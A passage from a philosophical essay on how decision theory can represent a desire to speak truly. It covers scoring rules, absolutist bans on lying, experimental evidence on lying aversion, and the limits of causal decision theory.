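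The classic treatment of proper rules is a 1971 paper by Leonard Savage. *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (Sono 2006) reprints much of its last section in English with a Japanese commentary. Savage was thinking of experts who are paid according to a rule, and two of his practical worries do not arise for Frank. One is that large payments distort reports, because an extra pound is worth less to an expert who already has many, and she adjusts her numbers accordingly. Frank's penalties avoid this problem because they are already measured in how much he minds them. The other worry is that some predictions never get tested. If a geologist advises against drilling a well and the company follows her advice, nobody finds out whether there was oil, so nobody can work out her payment. An intrinsic desire for accuracy doesn't require anyone to work out a payment, because the geologist's prediction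 was accurate or inaccurate whether or not anyone drills.

Savage also describes an expert he calls a "perfect fool", who always gives a very small probability to what actually happens and to nothing else. A client who noticed the pattern could learn as much from this expert as from an omniscient one. A speaker who only wanted hearers to learn the truth could therefore be content to be a perfect fool, provided the hearers had noticed the pattern, but for a speaker who wanted to be accurate this would be about the worst possible record.

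The quadratic penalty is an imperfect model of honesty because it barely penalizes small exaggerations. If a forecaster's credence is 0.7, reporting 0.71 instead adds only 0.0001 to her expected penalty. Suppose her credence is x and she also gains k for each unit by which she raises her report. Her best report is then x + k/2, as long as that is not above 1, so even the slightest interest in a high number leads her to shade the truth a little. Giving accuracy more weight reduces the shading but never removes it. Someone who refuses to shade at all must also want something else, presumably to report what she really thinks.

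### Sincerity

A desire for sincerity is simpler to include in the calculation, because whether Frank is sincere depends on what he believes, and he usually knows what he believes. If he believes p and says so, he gets the full value of a sincere statement, so that value isn't multiplied by Cr(p).

A desire to speak the truth and a desire to be sincere usually lead a speaker to say the same thing, but they differ in how much money it would take to change his answer. As a truth-lover's confidence in p falls from 95% to 55%, the price at which he will switch to "no" falls from 9 to 1. A speaker who cares about sincerity, and still thinks that p, would be just as insincere in switching at 55% as at 95%, so his price should stay the same. I suspect that this is closer to what most people mean by honesty. We would think badly of a consultant who, because she was unsure, sold the answer she thought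 less likely for a low price.

Sincerity can involve some uncertainty too. Savage thought it "by no means easy to elicit your own probabilities", mainly because they are vague. It is also unclear how confident someone must be to count as believing p outright. A speaker with a credence of 0.6 in p may believe neither p nor its negation. If he has to answer yes or no, wanting to say only what he believes doesn't help him choose, while wanting to say what is true favors yes. But he can normally avoid the problem by saying "probably", and he is usually much less uncertain about his own mind than about the world.

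### Can honesty be absolute?

Some people would say that no gain could justify a false statement. If the loss c is infinite, any chance that p is false gives asserting p an expected utility of minus infinity, so silence, which is still worth 0, is better. If Frank has to answer yes or no and has any doubt, both answers have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the calculation gives him no reason to say yes even when he is almost certain that yes is correct.

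If V counts everything Frank will ever say, then staying quiet now is also worth minus infinity, because there is still some chance that he will say something false later.

A lexical ranking, in which other goods only break ties, handles the forced question better. If Frank ranks his answers by how likely they are to be true, he should say yes whenever his credence in p is above 1/2. But suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being true and will save a thousand lives, and another has a 90.1% chance and will save nobody. He must choose the second. Exact ties are rare, so in practice nothing else he cares about will affect his choice. And if checking one more reference would make his answer even slightly more likely to be true, he should check it before answering, whatever else he could do with the time.

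Moral philosophers know this as a general problem for absolute prohibitions. Jackson and Smith, in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), discuss a skier who is about to kill several people. Shooting him would save them, but nobody is sure whether he is endangering them on purpose. Jackson and Smith assume that an absolutist would forbid killing him if he is not. Huemer, in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), describes three positions an absolutist could take on such a case. She could refuse to run any risk of doing the forbidden thing, apply the prohibition only when she is certain that the act is forbidden, or choose a level of risk above which the prohibition applies.

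Refusing to take any risk of breaking a moral rule is absurdly demanding. Huemer points out that any action might break a promise one has forgotten making, so a ban on risking a broken promise would forbid every action. Forbidding only certain violations is too permissive, because hardly anything is certain. Someone who was 99.99% sure that a statement was false could still make it for a large enough reward.

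A risk threshold leads to a paradox, although it looks more sensible. Suppose Frank must never run more than a 5% risk of speaking falsely, and that he can make two useful statements, each with an independent 4% chance of being false. Each is permissible whether or not he makes the other. Yet the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so he must not make both. If he makes a hundred statements, each with an independent 1% chance of being false, the chance of at least one falsehood is about 63%. Huemer finds it hard to accept that two actions could each be permissible regardless of the other but wrong together.

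Defenders of absolute prohibitions could reply, among other things, that the threshold applies to the combined risk of everything the agent does, so the second statement becomes impermissible once he has made the first. After a statement with a 4% risk, Frank could make only statements with a risk of about 1%, and soon he could say hardly anything. In Huemer's example, one jury might need only a 95% probability of guilt to convict, while another needs 99% because it has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence in another trial.

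Alternatively, the threshold could apply separately to each person at risk. Huemer tests this with a soldier, Joe, who can end a just war by any of three tactics, each of which would save many more lives than it takes. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, bomb a building whose 500 occupants have a 10% chance of all being innocent, or let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If the limit is a 10% risk to any one person, shooting the man is the only tactic forbidden. A limit on each statement has a similar result for honesty. Frank could make a hundred statements that each have a 10% chance of being false, and expect ten falsehoods, but he could not make a single statement with a 10.1% chance of being false.

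A third reply is to prohibit only what people do intentionally, since they know their own intentions. For honesty, this would mean banning insincerity instead of falsehood. Huemer reports that Jackson and Smith doubt whether anyone can be absolutely certain of her own intentions, but he thinks another problem is more serious. A pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy could claim that he did not specifically intend to kill innocent people, because his plan would have worked just as well if everyone in the city had been a soldier. To condemn him, the absolutist has to say that it is wrong to harm people whom one has good reason to think innocent, and then she must say how good the reason has to be. Similarly, a salesman who says whatever will close the deal, without forming a belief about whether it is true, could claim that he never intended to say anything he believed to be false.

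Perhaps an absolutist could ignore very small risks, but Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities seriously damages an agent's ability to make rational decisions. One reason for caution is that a possibility's probability depends on how finely we describe it. A 1% chance that p is false could consist of a thousand ways for p to be false, each with a chance of 1 in 100,000. If Frank ignores each of them, he ends up certain of p.

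Huemer's own solution is to drop the infinite weight. If an action that is certain to do the forbidden thing has a reason of weight W against it, then an action with probability *p* of doing it has a reason of weight *p* × W against it. For a speaker, W is the finite loss c from the earlier formula. This solution avoids the paradox of the two statements because expected losses add. Two statements that each have a 4% chance of being false have a combined expected loss of 0.08c, twice that of one, so if each is worth making regardless of the other, making both is worthwhile.

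The drawback is that a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite c. When c is 9, a benefit worth 10 is enough to justify saying something Frank knows to be false, if his only alternative is silence. He can make c as high as he likes. With b at 1 and c at 999, he needs to be more than 99.9% confident before he asserts anything for its own sake. But an absolutist will say that a large enough benefit would still justify a falsehood. She could insist that honesty removes options before she starts calculating, rather than being a value to weigh. That view is coherent, but she still has to decide how likely a statement is to be false before she removes it, so she faces Huemer's three positions again.

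### Many trivial truths

Frank has answered only one question so far, but he will say many things over his lifetime, and the calculation must include a way to add up their values. If each true statement is worth 1, he has a reason to spend his time reciting sums such as 2 + 2 = 4. Worse, if each false statement is worth −9, ten sums more than make up for a lie. Using the proportion of his statements that are true does not help, because a liar could raise it by reciting sums in private.

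A different repair is to give true statements no value and penalize only false ones. Then b is 0 and the threshold c/(b + c) is 1, so valuing truth in this way never gives Frank a reason to speak, and it gives him a reason to stay silent whenever he is less than certain. His desire would be that *if* he speaks, he speaks truly, and he could fully satisfy it by never speaking.

Someone who cares about speaking truly usually wants to give a true answer when asked, or to get it right when he has something to say, rather than to add to the number of true sentences. So it seems better to give Frank the gain b for answering a question truly, and to count it once, however many sentences he uses. Levi's measure of information could make b larger for an answer that settles more of the question. The loss c applies to every false statement, whether or not anyone asked for it. This treats true and false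 statements differently, as most honest people do. Under these rules, reciting sums gains Frank nothing and cannot compensate for a lie.

### One lie to prevent five

Suppose Frank can prevent five colleagues from lying to a client by telling the client one lie himself. If he assigns a utility of −9 to every lie, whoever tells it, then lying gives −9 and refusing gives −45. He should therefore lie, though many people who value honesty would refuse.

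Philip Pettit's essay *Consequentialism* (1991) explains the disagreement by distinguishing between promoting a value and honouring it. To promote honesty is to bring about as much of it as possible, wherever it occurs. To honour honesty is to be honest oneself, even if there is less honesty in the world as a result. Pettit, a consequentialist, thinks the right response to any value is to promote it. His opponents think people should honour at least some values.

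A utility function can imitate honouring by recording who tells the lie. If Frank counts only his own lies, as his value function allows, lying to the client lowers his utility by 9 and prevents nothing he counts, so he refuses.

This works less well if the five lies are his own. Suppose that telling one lie today would spare Frank an awkward situation next week in which he would tell five. All six lies are his, so the comparison is again 9 against 45. If he is to honour honesty in this case, his values must also depend on the time, so that each decision counts only the lies he would tell at that time.

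Indexing utility to the time of the choice has the clear advantage of making silence now worth 0, because tomorrow's possible falsehoods no longer enter today's calculation. But Frank would then not give up a penny today to avoid five lies next week, which is a strange attitude for someone who values honesty.

He could compromise by giving today's lies a value of −50 and later ones −9. He would then refuse to lie today to prevent five later lies, which have a total value of −45, but would lie to prevent six, which total −54. His preferences also change as time passes. Suppose he learns on Monday that a lie on Tuesday would prevent five on Wednesday. All six are still in the future, so each has a value of −9 and he wants himself to tell the Tuesday lie. When Tuesday comes, that lie has a value of −50 and he refuses. He would therefore pay on Monday to bind himself to lying, then pay on Tuesday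 to get out of it.

Someone who honours honesty would reject both the sixth lie and Monday's plan. She doesn't think that lying to prevent lies is wrong today but a good idea tomorrow. She could avoid the reversal by giving a special disvalue to lying, at any time, as a means of preventing other lies. But to refuse no matter how many lies were at stake, she would have to make that disvalue infinite. If it is merely large, she must think that a lie told to prevent five others is much worse than an ordinary lie told for money, which is hard to believe. Utilities that depend on the agent and the time can reproduce many of her choices, but they fit her reasons rather badly.

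None of this affects Frank's answer about L, because he makes one statement at one time and nobody else's honesty depends on it. If he may also stay silent, affirming L is worth b × Cr(L) − c × (1 − Cr(L)) to him, provided that L would be just as likely to be true if he affirmed it.

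## Do people value truth-telling apart from its results?

Schwarz stipulates that Frank cares about speaking the truth. A theory of rational choice should be able to represent that desire even if nobody had it, but failing to do so is a more serious problem if the desire is common. Economists have traditionally assumed that it doesn't exist. Mechanism design, for example, is the study of rules for getting people to reveal what they know. Its central assumption, according to *Mechanism Design with Moral Bidders* (2021), is that people lie whenever it is profitable.

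*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016, revised 2019) pooled 90 experiments in which people could lie for money without anyone being able to prove it. The 44,390 participants, from 47 countries, gave up on average about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. They may have wanted to tell the truth for its own sake, but they may also have wanted to look honest, think well of themselves, or avoid hurting someone.

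### A cost of lying

Economists usually model an aversion to lying by subtracting a cost from the speaker's material payoff:

$$U(r, \omega) = m(r) - k\,C(r, \omega)$$

Here ω is the true state, r is what the speaker reports, m(r) is what she gains from reporting it, C measures how bad the lie is, and k measures how much she minds lying. In the simplest version, C is 1 for any false report and 0 for a true one. If k is 3, she will tell a lie that gains her 5 but not one that gains her 2. In other versions, C grows with the distance between r and ω, so bigger lies count as worse.

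Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, emphasizes that the lying cost in his model depends only on what the speaker says and what is true of her. It therefore does not depend on what her words cause. If two people said the same words to the same hearer, with exactly the same effects, only the one whose words were false would incur the cost.

A cost of this form need not reflect an intrinsic desire, though. Kartik also uses it to represent the risk of a fine after an audit and the effort of falsifying accounts. The effort a manager needs to falsify accounts depends on both the report and the truth, even if she has no objection to lying.

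His main result concerns a speaker who wants a hearer to think more highly of her than the truth warrants. Suppose each job applicant has a quality between 0 and 1 and makes a claim about it to employers. Employers expect exaggeration and discount for it, so an applicant who told the truth would seem worse than she is. Almost everyone therefore exaggerates, even though lying carries a penalty and employers are not fooled on average. But nobody can claim more than 1, so applicants near the top all make the same claim. Kartik proves that, if better applicants never make lower claims than worse ones, the claims cannot reveal everyone's quality, however large k is. Larger values of k only bring the claims closer to the truth.

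These applicants mind saying things that are literally false. If they minded only giving the employer a false belief, they would have no reason to mind making a claim that the employer correctly discounts.

### Reports that nobody can check

In 2013, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi published the experimental design used to collect the pooled data. Their study had 979 participants in Switzerland. Each participant rolls a die in private, reports the result, and is paid according to the report. The experimenters can't tell whether a particular person lied, but they know how often each number should come up, so they can measure how far the group's reports differ from what they would expect if everyone were honest.

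Abeler and colleagues compared experiments with different payments by putting every report on a scale from −1 for the lowest-paying report to 1 for the highest-paying, with 0 set at what honest people would earn on average. The average report was 0.234, but it would have been 1 if everyone had claimed the maximum. If a coin toss pays $1 for heads and nothing for tails, honest people would earn 50 cents on average, and an average of 0.234 corresponds to about 62 cents. If nobody who gets heads reports tails, about 23% of those who get tails lie.

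The exact figure is less certain than the sample size suggests. When Abeler and colleagues allow for similarities among people in the same study, they can rule out only averages of 0.38 or more, though 0.38 is still far below 1. The pattern is also robust. People did not start claiming the maximum when they reported up to 50 times, and they behaved much the same when the money came from another participant instead of the experimenter.

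Raising the stakes from a few cents to $50 also made hardly any difference, which is a problem for the simplest model. If someone dislikes lying as much as losing $3, she should be honest when a lie would gain her $1 and lie when it would gain her $10. Perhaps few people have an aversion to lying that falls within the range the experiments covered. Or perhaps the aversion grows with the amount at stake, as it does in some of the models that Abeler and colleagues discuss, which would mean that people mind profiting from a lie as well as saying something false.

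The simplest model also fails to explain why people tell partial lies. In almost all of the experiments with six outcomes, participants reported the second-highest outcome more than one time in six. Someone who is equally averse to every lie, and has decided to lie, would gain most by claiming the highest. People might hold back because they are more averse to bigger lies, or because reporting the highest outcome looks suspicious.

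### Being honest and looking honest

To include suspicion, Abeler and colleagues add a third term:

$$U = u(r) - \theta_L\,c(r, \omega) - \theta_R\,v(\Lambda(r))$$

Λ(r) is the proportion of liars among the people who report r, v turns that proportion into a reputational penalty, and the two θs are the weights a person gives to lying and to looking like a liar. An honest person who rolls a six still incurs the reputational penalty, because others suspect everyone who reports a six, but she incurs no penalty for lying.

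A simple version of the model, calibrated for a die that pays 1 to 6, gives everyone a lying cost of 3 but lets people differ in how much they care about being suspected of lying. In equilibrium, about 15% of reported fives and 37% of reported sixes are lies, and all lower reports are honest. The following table applies these figures to three people who each rolled a one.

| Weight on reputation | Report one | Report five | Report six |
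|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.70 | **2.26** |
| 5 | 1 | **1.25** | 1.15 |
| 10 | **1** | 0.50 | −0.70 |

The first person lies as much as possible, the second tells a partial lie, and the third tells the truth. A false report of two, three or four is never better than the truth here. The model predicts that 7% of the population will report a one and 27% a six, which is close to the pooled data.

Many other models could fit those data, so Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with 1,610 students. In one, participants drew a chip worth £4 or £10 from an envelope of 50. Five chips were worth £10 in a first group of 146 people, and thirty were worth £10 in a second group of 328. About 131 people in each group should have drawn £4, but 80 reported £4 in the first group and only 43 in the second. If nobody under-reported, 39% of those who drew £4 lied when £10 was rare and 67% lied when it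 was common. Aversion to lying can't explain this difference by itself, because the lie was the same in both groups. Concern for reputation can explain it, because a claim to have drawn £10 is more believable when most chips are worth £10.

Another experiment varied whether the researchers could learn the true draw. Participants drew a number from 1 to 10, either by hand (155 people) or on a computer that recorded it (133 people). The computer group took their own coins from an envelope and left without giving their names, so nobody could punish them for lying. They still over-reported much less than the group that drew by hand. A 2018 study by Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel also varied the odds of the draw and whether researchers could observe it, and Abeler and colleagues describe its results as similar to their own. The pooled data include 207 participants from that study.

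People want to look honest. This desire can even lead them to lie, as when players in Choshen-Hillel and colleagues' game of chance under-reported their wins. But it does not seem to be enough on its own to explain what people report. Someone who cared only about money and reputation would have the same reasons for reporting a six whether she had rolled a six or a one. Abeler and colleagues find that models of such people often predict that everyone will make the same report, which never happened in the pooled data.

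They also tested whether people lie more when they think others do. They led 340 participants to expect different amounts of over-reporting, so that one group thought 41% of earlier participants had reported £10 and the other thought 62% had. In the first group, 55% then reported £10 themselves, compared with 49% in the second, which is not a significant difference. The experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about 15 percentage points.

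Only two of the models considered fit the results of every test, and both combine an aversion to lying with a concern for reputation. The evidence that people care about honesty itself, as well as about seeming honest, is fairly strong, though someone could still propose another model that fits.

### Sparing the hearer

In the die-roll experiments, there is usually no hearer who loses money because of a lie. Uri Gneezy's *Deception* (2005) reports an earlier experiment in which there was. A sender knows how much two options pay each player and tells a receiver which one will earn the receiver more. The receiver, who doesn't know the payments, then chooses. About 80% of receivers followed the message, and about 80% of senders expected their receiver to follow it.

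To check whether senders were only being generous, Gneezy also let people choose between the same payments without sending a message. Their choice took effect with a probability of 80%, to match the chance that a receiver would follow. Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), in a paper also called *Deception*, give the results:

| Sender and receiver get, if the receiver follows the truth | Sender and receiver get, if the receiver follows the lie | Senders who lied | People who chose the selfish option without a message |
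|---|---|---|---|
| $5 and $6 | $6 and $5 | 36% | 66% |
| $5 and $15 | $6 and $5 | 17% | 42% |
| $5 and $15 | $15 and $5 | 52% | 91% |

In every row, people were less willing to take the money when they had to lie for it. They also lied less when the lie would cost the receiver $10 instead of $1, so a fixed aversion to lying can't fully explain their choices. But much of that drop seems unrelated to lying, because the share of people who chose the selfish option without a message also fell, from 66% to 42%. If similar people took part in both versions, 55%, 40% and 57% of those willing to take the money were willing to lie for it. The aversion to lying looks more stable in these figures than in the raw lie rates.

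Battigalli and colleagues propose guilt as an explanation. In their model, a sender's utility is her payment minus a multiple of the receiver's disappointment, which is how far his payment falls short of what he expected. Under certain assumptions about what senders believe, the model predicts the observed order of lie rates. The second lie earns the sender as little as the first but disappoints the receiver more. The third disappoints him as much as the second but earns the sender ten times as much.

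Guilt could also explain why some lies bother nobody. After a poker hand, the professional player Phil Hellmuth lied to an opponent about which cards he had held. He says he never lies outside poker. Battigalli and colleagues suggest that he felt no remorse because poker players don't expect the truth from one another, so a lie doesn't disappoint them.

If guilt were the only reason people avoid lying, a causal theory could easily account for it, since the hearer's disappointment is an effect of what the speaker said. But guilt alone does not easily explain the gap between the last two columns. Battigalli and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because some senders dislike lying in itself, and receivers who know this expect more and are easier to disappoint. The guilt explanation also fails the tests that Abeler and colleagues ran, because it predicts that neither the odds of a good draw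 nor whether the draw is recorded will matter.

A true message may also be an attempt to deceive. Matthias Sutter repeated Gneezy's experiment in 2009 and asked senders what they expected the receiver to do. He concluded that a significant fraction told the truth because they thought the receiver would do the opposite. Like Augustine's man who warns a distrustful traveller about robbers, these senders tell the truth but count on not being believed. *Who's the deceiver?*, by Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini, studies games in which players can deceive in this way.

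### Lies that benefit everyone

If a lie would make both people better off, neither selfishness nor concern for the hearer is a reason to tell the truth. In *White Lies*, Erat and Gneezy (2012) call such a lie a Pareto white lie. They told 102 senders that a die had come up two and asked them to tell a receiver what number it had shown. Both players got $20 if the receiver picked the right number and $30 if he picked a wrong one. The receiver did not know the payoffs. Thirty-five percent of senders told the truth, and Erat and Gneezy concluded that many people have a pure aversion to lying, independent of their preferences about outcomes.

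That conclusion follows only if the senders expected receivers to believe them. Suppose a sender thinks the receiver will pick the number in her message with probability p, and otherwise pick one of the other five at random. Her chance of getting the lower payment is then p if she tells the truth and (1 − p)/5 if she lies. Telling the truth therefore costs her money only if p is more than 1/6.

In *Who never tells a lie?*, Vanberg repeated the experiment with 106 senders in Heidelberg and asked them what they expected the receiver to do. Thirty percent (32 people) told the truth, but 24 of them expected the receiver to pick a different number, and 19 of those 24 said they had chosen their message to get the highest payment. Between 6% and 16% of senders behaved as if they had a pure aversion to lying, depending on how Vanberg counts the unclear cases. Senders earned no money for their answers,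 so the answers may be unreliable.

Vanberg then designed a game in which receivers would be more likely to trust the message. He told both players that they would always receive the same payment, called them a team, and let them play eight rounds. Each of the 36 participants had two turns as a sender in which a wrong guess would pay both players €12 and a right guess would pay both €6. Senders expected the receiver to follow the message in 93% of these turns, and they lied in all of those. In a second experiment, receivers could say beforehand whether they would follow the message. When a receiver promised to follow it and a lie would benefit both players, every sender lied.

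Vanberg found no evidence of a pure aversion to lying, but his results are compatible with one. With only 36 people, the true share who would refuse such a lie could still be about 8%. More importantly, the experiment tests whether people refuse to lie when each player stands to gain €6. A sender who minded lying as much as losing €3 would still have lied, even though she valued truth for its own sake. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that many people treat honesty as absolute, but weaker evidence against the idea that people have a desire of finite strength, like Frank's.

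Some people may also think an agreed team strategy is not lying. The poker example suggests that what people count as a lie depends on the setting.

Evidence from other experiments is mixed. *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?* (2020) reviews 13 experiments, ten of which found a significant aversion to lies that benefit both people. In one of the other three, lying raised both people's pay from $0.10 to $0.15, and the vast majority of participants lied. The review also presents new coin-tossing experiments from the UK and China, in which many participants inflated their reports slightly but avoided the lie that would have paid the most. A desire to look honest could also explain this behavior.

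### Truth, sincerity and self-image

The aversion to lying that remains after these tests could have several sources. Abeler and colleagues include moral and religious beliefs, social norms, self-image and reluctance to defy whoever is asking. A good self-image, unlike speaking truly, could be an effect of what someone says. But the experiments can't separate a desire for a good self-image from a desire to speak truly, because participants see the die, remember the result, and know whether they lied.

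The experiments also don't show whether people value truth or sincerity, because someone who has seen a two and says "two" is being both truthful and sincere. To separate the two motives, researchers would need speakers who are unsure of the facts. They could ask, for instance, whether someone would pay to make her answer more likely to be true even if she would never find out whether it was. A person who cared only about her self-image or her sincerity would have less reason to pay.

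Some people seem not to care what telling the truth will earn them. *On the heterogeneity of people's (dis)honest behavior along two dimensions* (2017) reports an experiment in which some participants told the truth without first finding out how much it paid, while others checked and lied only if the payment was low. The simplest explanation is that the first group was so averse to lying that no available payment would have changed their answers. Someone with a strong desire to speak truly would behave this way, but so would someone with a strong desire to be sincere.

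### What a slight preference for honesty can achieve

A preference for truth can matter even if it is too weak to outweigh any material gain. In 2012, Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen studied mechanisms in which at least one participant is "partially honest", meaning she tells the truth unless a lie would get her a better outcome.

A committee wants to give a prize to whichever of three colleagues, Ann, Ben and Cara, had a certain idea. All three know who it was, but the committee doesn't. Each wants the prize and, failing that, doesn't care who gets it. Suppose first that none of them cares about truth. Whatever rules the committee adopts, any given combination of messages gives each colleague the same payoff no matter who had the idea. So if a combination is an equilibrium when Ann had the idea, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own message, it is also an equilibrium when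 Ben had it. If it gives Ann the prize when she deserves it, it can also give her the prize when Ben deserves it, so no set of rules can ensure that the right person wins.

Now suppose at least one of the three is partially honest. The committee asks each colleague to name the person who had the idea and to write down a whole number. If at least two name the same person, that person wins. If all three name different people, whoever wrote the highest number wins, with ties broken alphabetically. Suppose Ann had the idea.

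- If all three name Ben, the honest colleague can name Ann instead. Ben still has two votes and still wins, but her statement is now true, so she prefers to switch. The same holds if all three name Cara.
- If exactly two name the same person, at least one of those two is not the winner. She can switch to the name that nobody has used and write a higher number than the others. All three names are then different, and she wins the prize.
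- If all three name different people, either loser can win by writing a higher number.
- If all three name Ann, nobody can change the result alone, and the honest colleague would only make her statement false by switching.

In every equilibrium, everyone names Ann, so the committee gets the right answer without knowing which colleague is honest. If nobody were honest, all three naming Ben would also be an equilibrium, because no one could gain by switching to Ann. The honest colleague rules this out because she wants to tell the truth even when her answer won't change who wins.

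This works because no two colleagues want the same person to win. If Ann and Cara both most wanted Ben to win, they could both name him. Even if both were partially honest, neither would have a reason to stop, because she would lose her preferred outcome by telling the truth. The committee would then need someone who cared enough about the truth to give something up for it.

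## What goes wrong when only causal consequences count?

When the partially honest colleague names Ann, knowing that Ben will win anyway, she changes nothing except what she has said. Her preference for naming Ann is easy to understand, but a theory that counts only the effects of an act cannot account for it. Such a theory is tempting because it seems to follow from the guiding idea of causal decision theory (CDT). Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* quotes Brian Skyrms, one of the founders of CDT, who wrote in 1982 that practical reason "should evaluate actions in terms of their causal consequences".

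Slogans like this are meant to exclude mere evidence, such as the good news that a one-boxer gets about the demon's prediction. But when Frank affirms L and L is true, he has done what he wanted to do, not just produced evidence that something he wants has happened elsewhere.

### Speaking and speaking truly

Frank's speaking truly consists of his utterance and the truth of L. By speaking, he causes neither, because an utterance does not cause itself and L was already true. He causes some sounds, but they would be the same if L were false.

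A standard example of this kind of connection is the death of Socrates. When he died in prison, his wife Xanthippe immediately became a widow, wherever she was and whether or not she knew. No signal had to travel from the prison to her. Kim (1974), in *Noncausal connections*, held that her widowhood depends on his death, although the death does not cause it.

Others have disagreed about what her widowhood is. Theopolis Institute's *Cambridge Non-Events* (2008) reports a reply that Paul Helm published in 1975. Philosophers call becoming a widow a "Cambridge" event because it changes Xanthippe's relation to Socrates without changing Xanthippe herself. Helm argued that such events are not really events, so they can't depend on anything, causally or otherwise. The essay *Is the death of Socrates the cause of Xanthippe's becoming a widow* suggests instead that the death and the widowhood are a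 single event. It compares them to a monarch ennobling someone by tapping him on the shoulder with a sword.

Frank's case has the same structure. His utterance corresponds to the death, his speaking truly to the widowhood, and the truth of L to the marriage, which was already in place. His speaking truly is not an effect of his utterance on any of these three views. If Kim is right, it depends on the utterance but is not caused by it. If Helm is right, it is not an event, so nothing causes it. And if the utterance and the true utterance are the same event, the first could cause the second only by causing itself.

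David Lewis built a similar requirement into his account of causal dependence. As Gallow explains it, one event causally depends on another if the first would be more likely to happen if the second happened than if it didn't, and the two are distinct, meaning roughly that they share no parts. If they didn't have to be distinct, every event would causally depend on itself, since it is certain to happen if it happens and certain not to if it doesn't. Frank's true utterance meets the condition about chances because, if L is true, he is certain to speak truly if he affirms it and certain not to if he denies it. But the true utterance is not distinct from his act of affirming L, so it does not causally depend on that act.

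*Counterfactual Decision Theory* (Hedden 2023) describes cases like this as ones in which an act constitutes a good outcome instead of causing it. Gallow discusses an example of someone who can go for a walk or sit at home in the hour before dinner. She cares only about whether she walks and whether she gets cake or jello, and the dinner is already made. Walking won't change the dessert, so it causes nothing she wants. If only effects counted, she would have no reason to prefer walking to sitting, but she obviously should go for the walk.

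Frank's desire is harder to accommodate than the walker's. She knows that she will get what she wants by walking, but he can only be more or less confident that affirming L is speaking truly.

### Sobel's formula

The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel, another founder of CDT, defined expected utility in a way that appears to limit it to effects. His definition uses a special conditional, which Schwarz writes as A □→ B. It is true if and only if one of the following holds:

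- B is the case and would remain the case if A were the case.
- B is not the case, but it would be the case as a causal consequence of A if A were the case.

The first clause covers things that the agent's choice leaves unchanged. Another of Hedden's examples, which Gallow also discusses, shows why a theory should include something like it. You want a window broken, and someone has just thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw your own rock, it will deflect the first one and break the window itself. Suppose a broken window is worth 10 and the effort of throwing subtracts 1. If only effects counted, throwing would be worth 9 and doing nothing 0. But the window will break either way, so throwing is a waste of effort. Sobel's first clause counts the broken window in favor of both options, so doing nothing is worth 10 and throwing 9.

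Sobel's own formula sums over possible worlds. Schwarz also considers a simpler variant that sums over outcomes:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{O} Cr(A \;\Box\!\!\to O)\,V(O)$$

Suppose Frank has to affirm or deny L, his credence in L is 0.9, and he cares only about speaking truly. Let a true answer have a value of 1 and a false one a value of 0. Speaking truly would not be a causal consequence of either answer. If only causal consequences count, its weight is therefore 0 in both calculations:

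$$EU(\text{affirm}) = 0 \times 1 = 0, \qquad EU(\text{deny}) = 0 \times 1 = 0$$

The result would be the same if Frank were certain of L or if a true answer were worth 1,000. Schwarz concludes that the formula wrongly makes Frank's desire irrelevant to what he should say.

Once the desire to tell the truth no longer counts, the slightest effect of either answer can determine which one Frank should give. Suppose a true answer is worth 10 more to him than a false one, and someone offers to pay him for denying L. On the ordinary calculation, he should refuse any payment worth less than 10 × (2 × 0.9 − 1) = 8. If only effects count, he should deny L even for a penny.

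Sobel's first clause complicates this result, although it does not help Frank. Suppose that Frank will in fact affirm L and that L is true. Then he does speak truly, and would still do so if he affirmed L, so the first clause gives speaking truly some weight. The weight for affirming L is Frank's credence that he will affirm L and L is true, and the weight for denying L is his credence that he will deny L and L is false.

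Suppose Frank expects to give in to pressure and thinks there is only a 5% chance that he will affirm L, whether or not it is true. Then

$$EU(\text{affirm}) = 0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.045, \qquad EU(\text{deny}) = 0.95 \times 0.1 = 0.095$$

By this calculation, he should deny a theory that he thinks is 90% likely to be true, because he expects to deny it. If he thought he was more than 10% likely to affirm L, the calculation would favor affirming it. His desire now makes a difference, but which answer it supports depends on what he predicts he will say. That prediction gives someone who wants to speak truly no reason to prefer either answer.

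### A looser definition of consequence

Perhaps the trouble comes from a needlessly narrow definition of "causal consequence". In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1978) calculate expected utility with ordinary counterfactuals, which Schwarz writes as A > B. As Schwarz reads them, they suggest that this is equivalent to counting causal consequences, where B is a causal consequence of A if B would hold if the agent did A, but would not hold if she did at least one of the alternatives.

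This definition makes speaking truly a consequence of affirming L. Suppose L is true and would be true whatever Frank said. He would then speak truly if he affirmed L but not if he denied it. His desire therefore counts, and the expected utilities are 0.9 for affirming L and 0.1 for denying it, as they should be.

But the definition also makes affirming L a consequence of affirming L, because Frank would affirm L if he affirmed it and would not if he denied it. Schwarz points out that every act would then be a causal consequence of itself. The definition would also make Xanthippe's widowhood an effect of Socrates's death, and of anything that killed him, if an alternative would have kept him alive.

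The definition is too narrow as well as too broad. In the window example, your throw would cause the window to break, but the window would also break if you did nothing. Since no alternative leaves it intact, the definition does not count the breaking as a consequence of your throw. The definition therefore doesn't match what people ordinarily mean by an effect.

The definition rescues Frank's desire by making Sobel's causal restriction exclude nothing. Suppose B would hold if the agent did A. If B already holds, it meets Sobel's first clause. If B does not hold, the agent is not doing A, because otherwise B would hold. What she is actually doing is therefore an alternative to A under which B does not hold. By the definition, B is then a causal consequence of A, so it meets Sobel's second clause. The special conditional is therefore true whenever the ordinary counterfactual is.

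Schwarz says that Gibbard and Harper credit this definition to Sobel. Schwarz looked for it in a 1971 article but could not find it. Gibbard and Harper list a different article in their references, "Utilitarianisms: Simple and General", from 1970.

### Counting whole worlds

Sobel's actual formula replaces outcomes with complete possible worlds:

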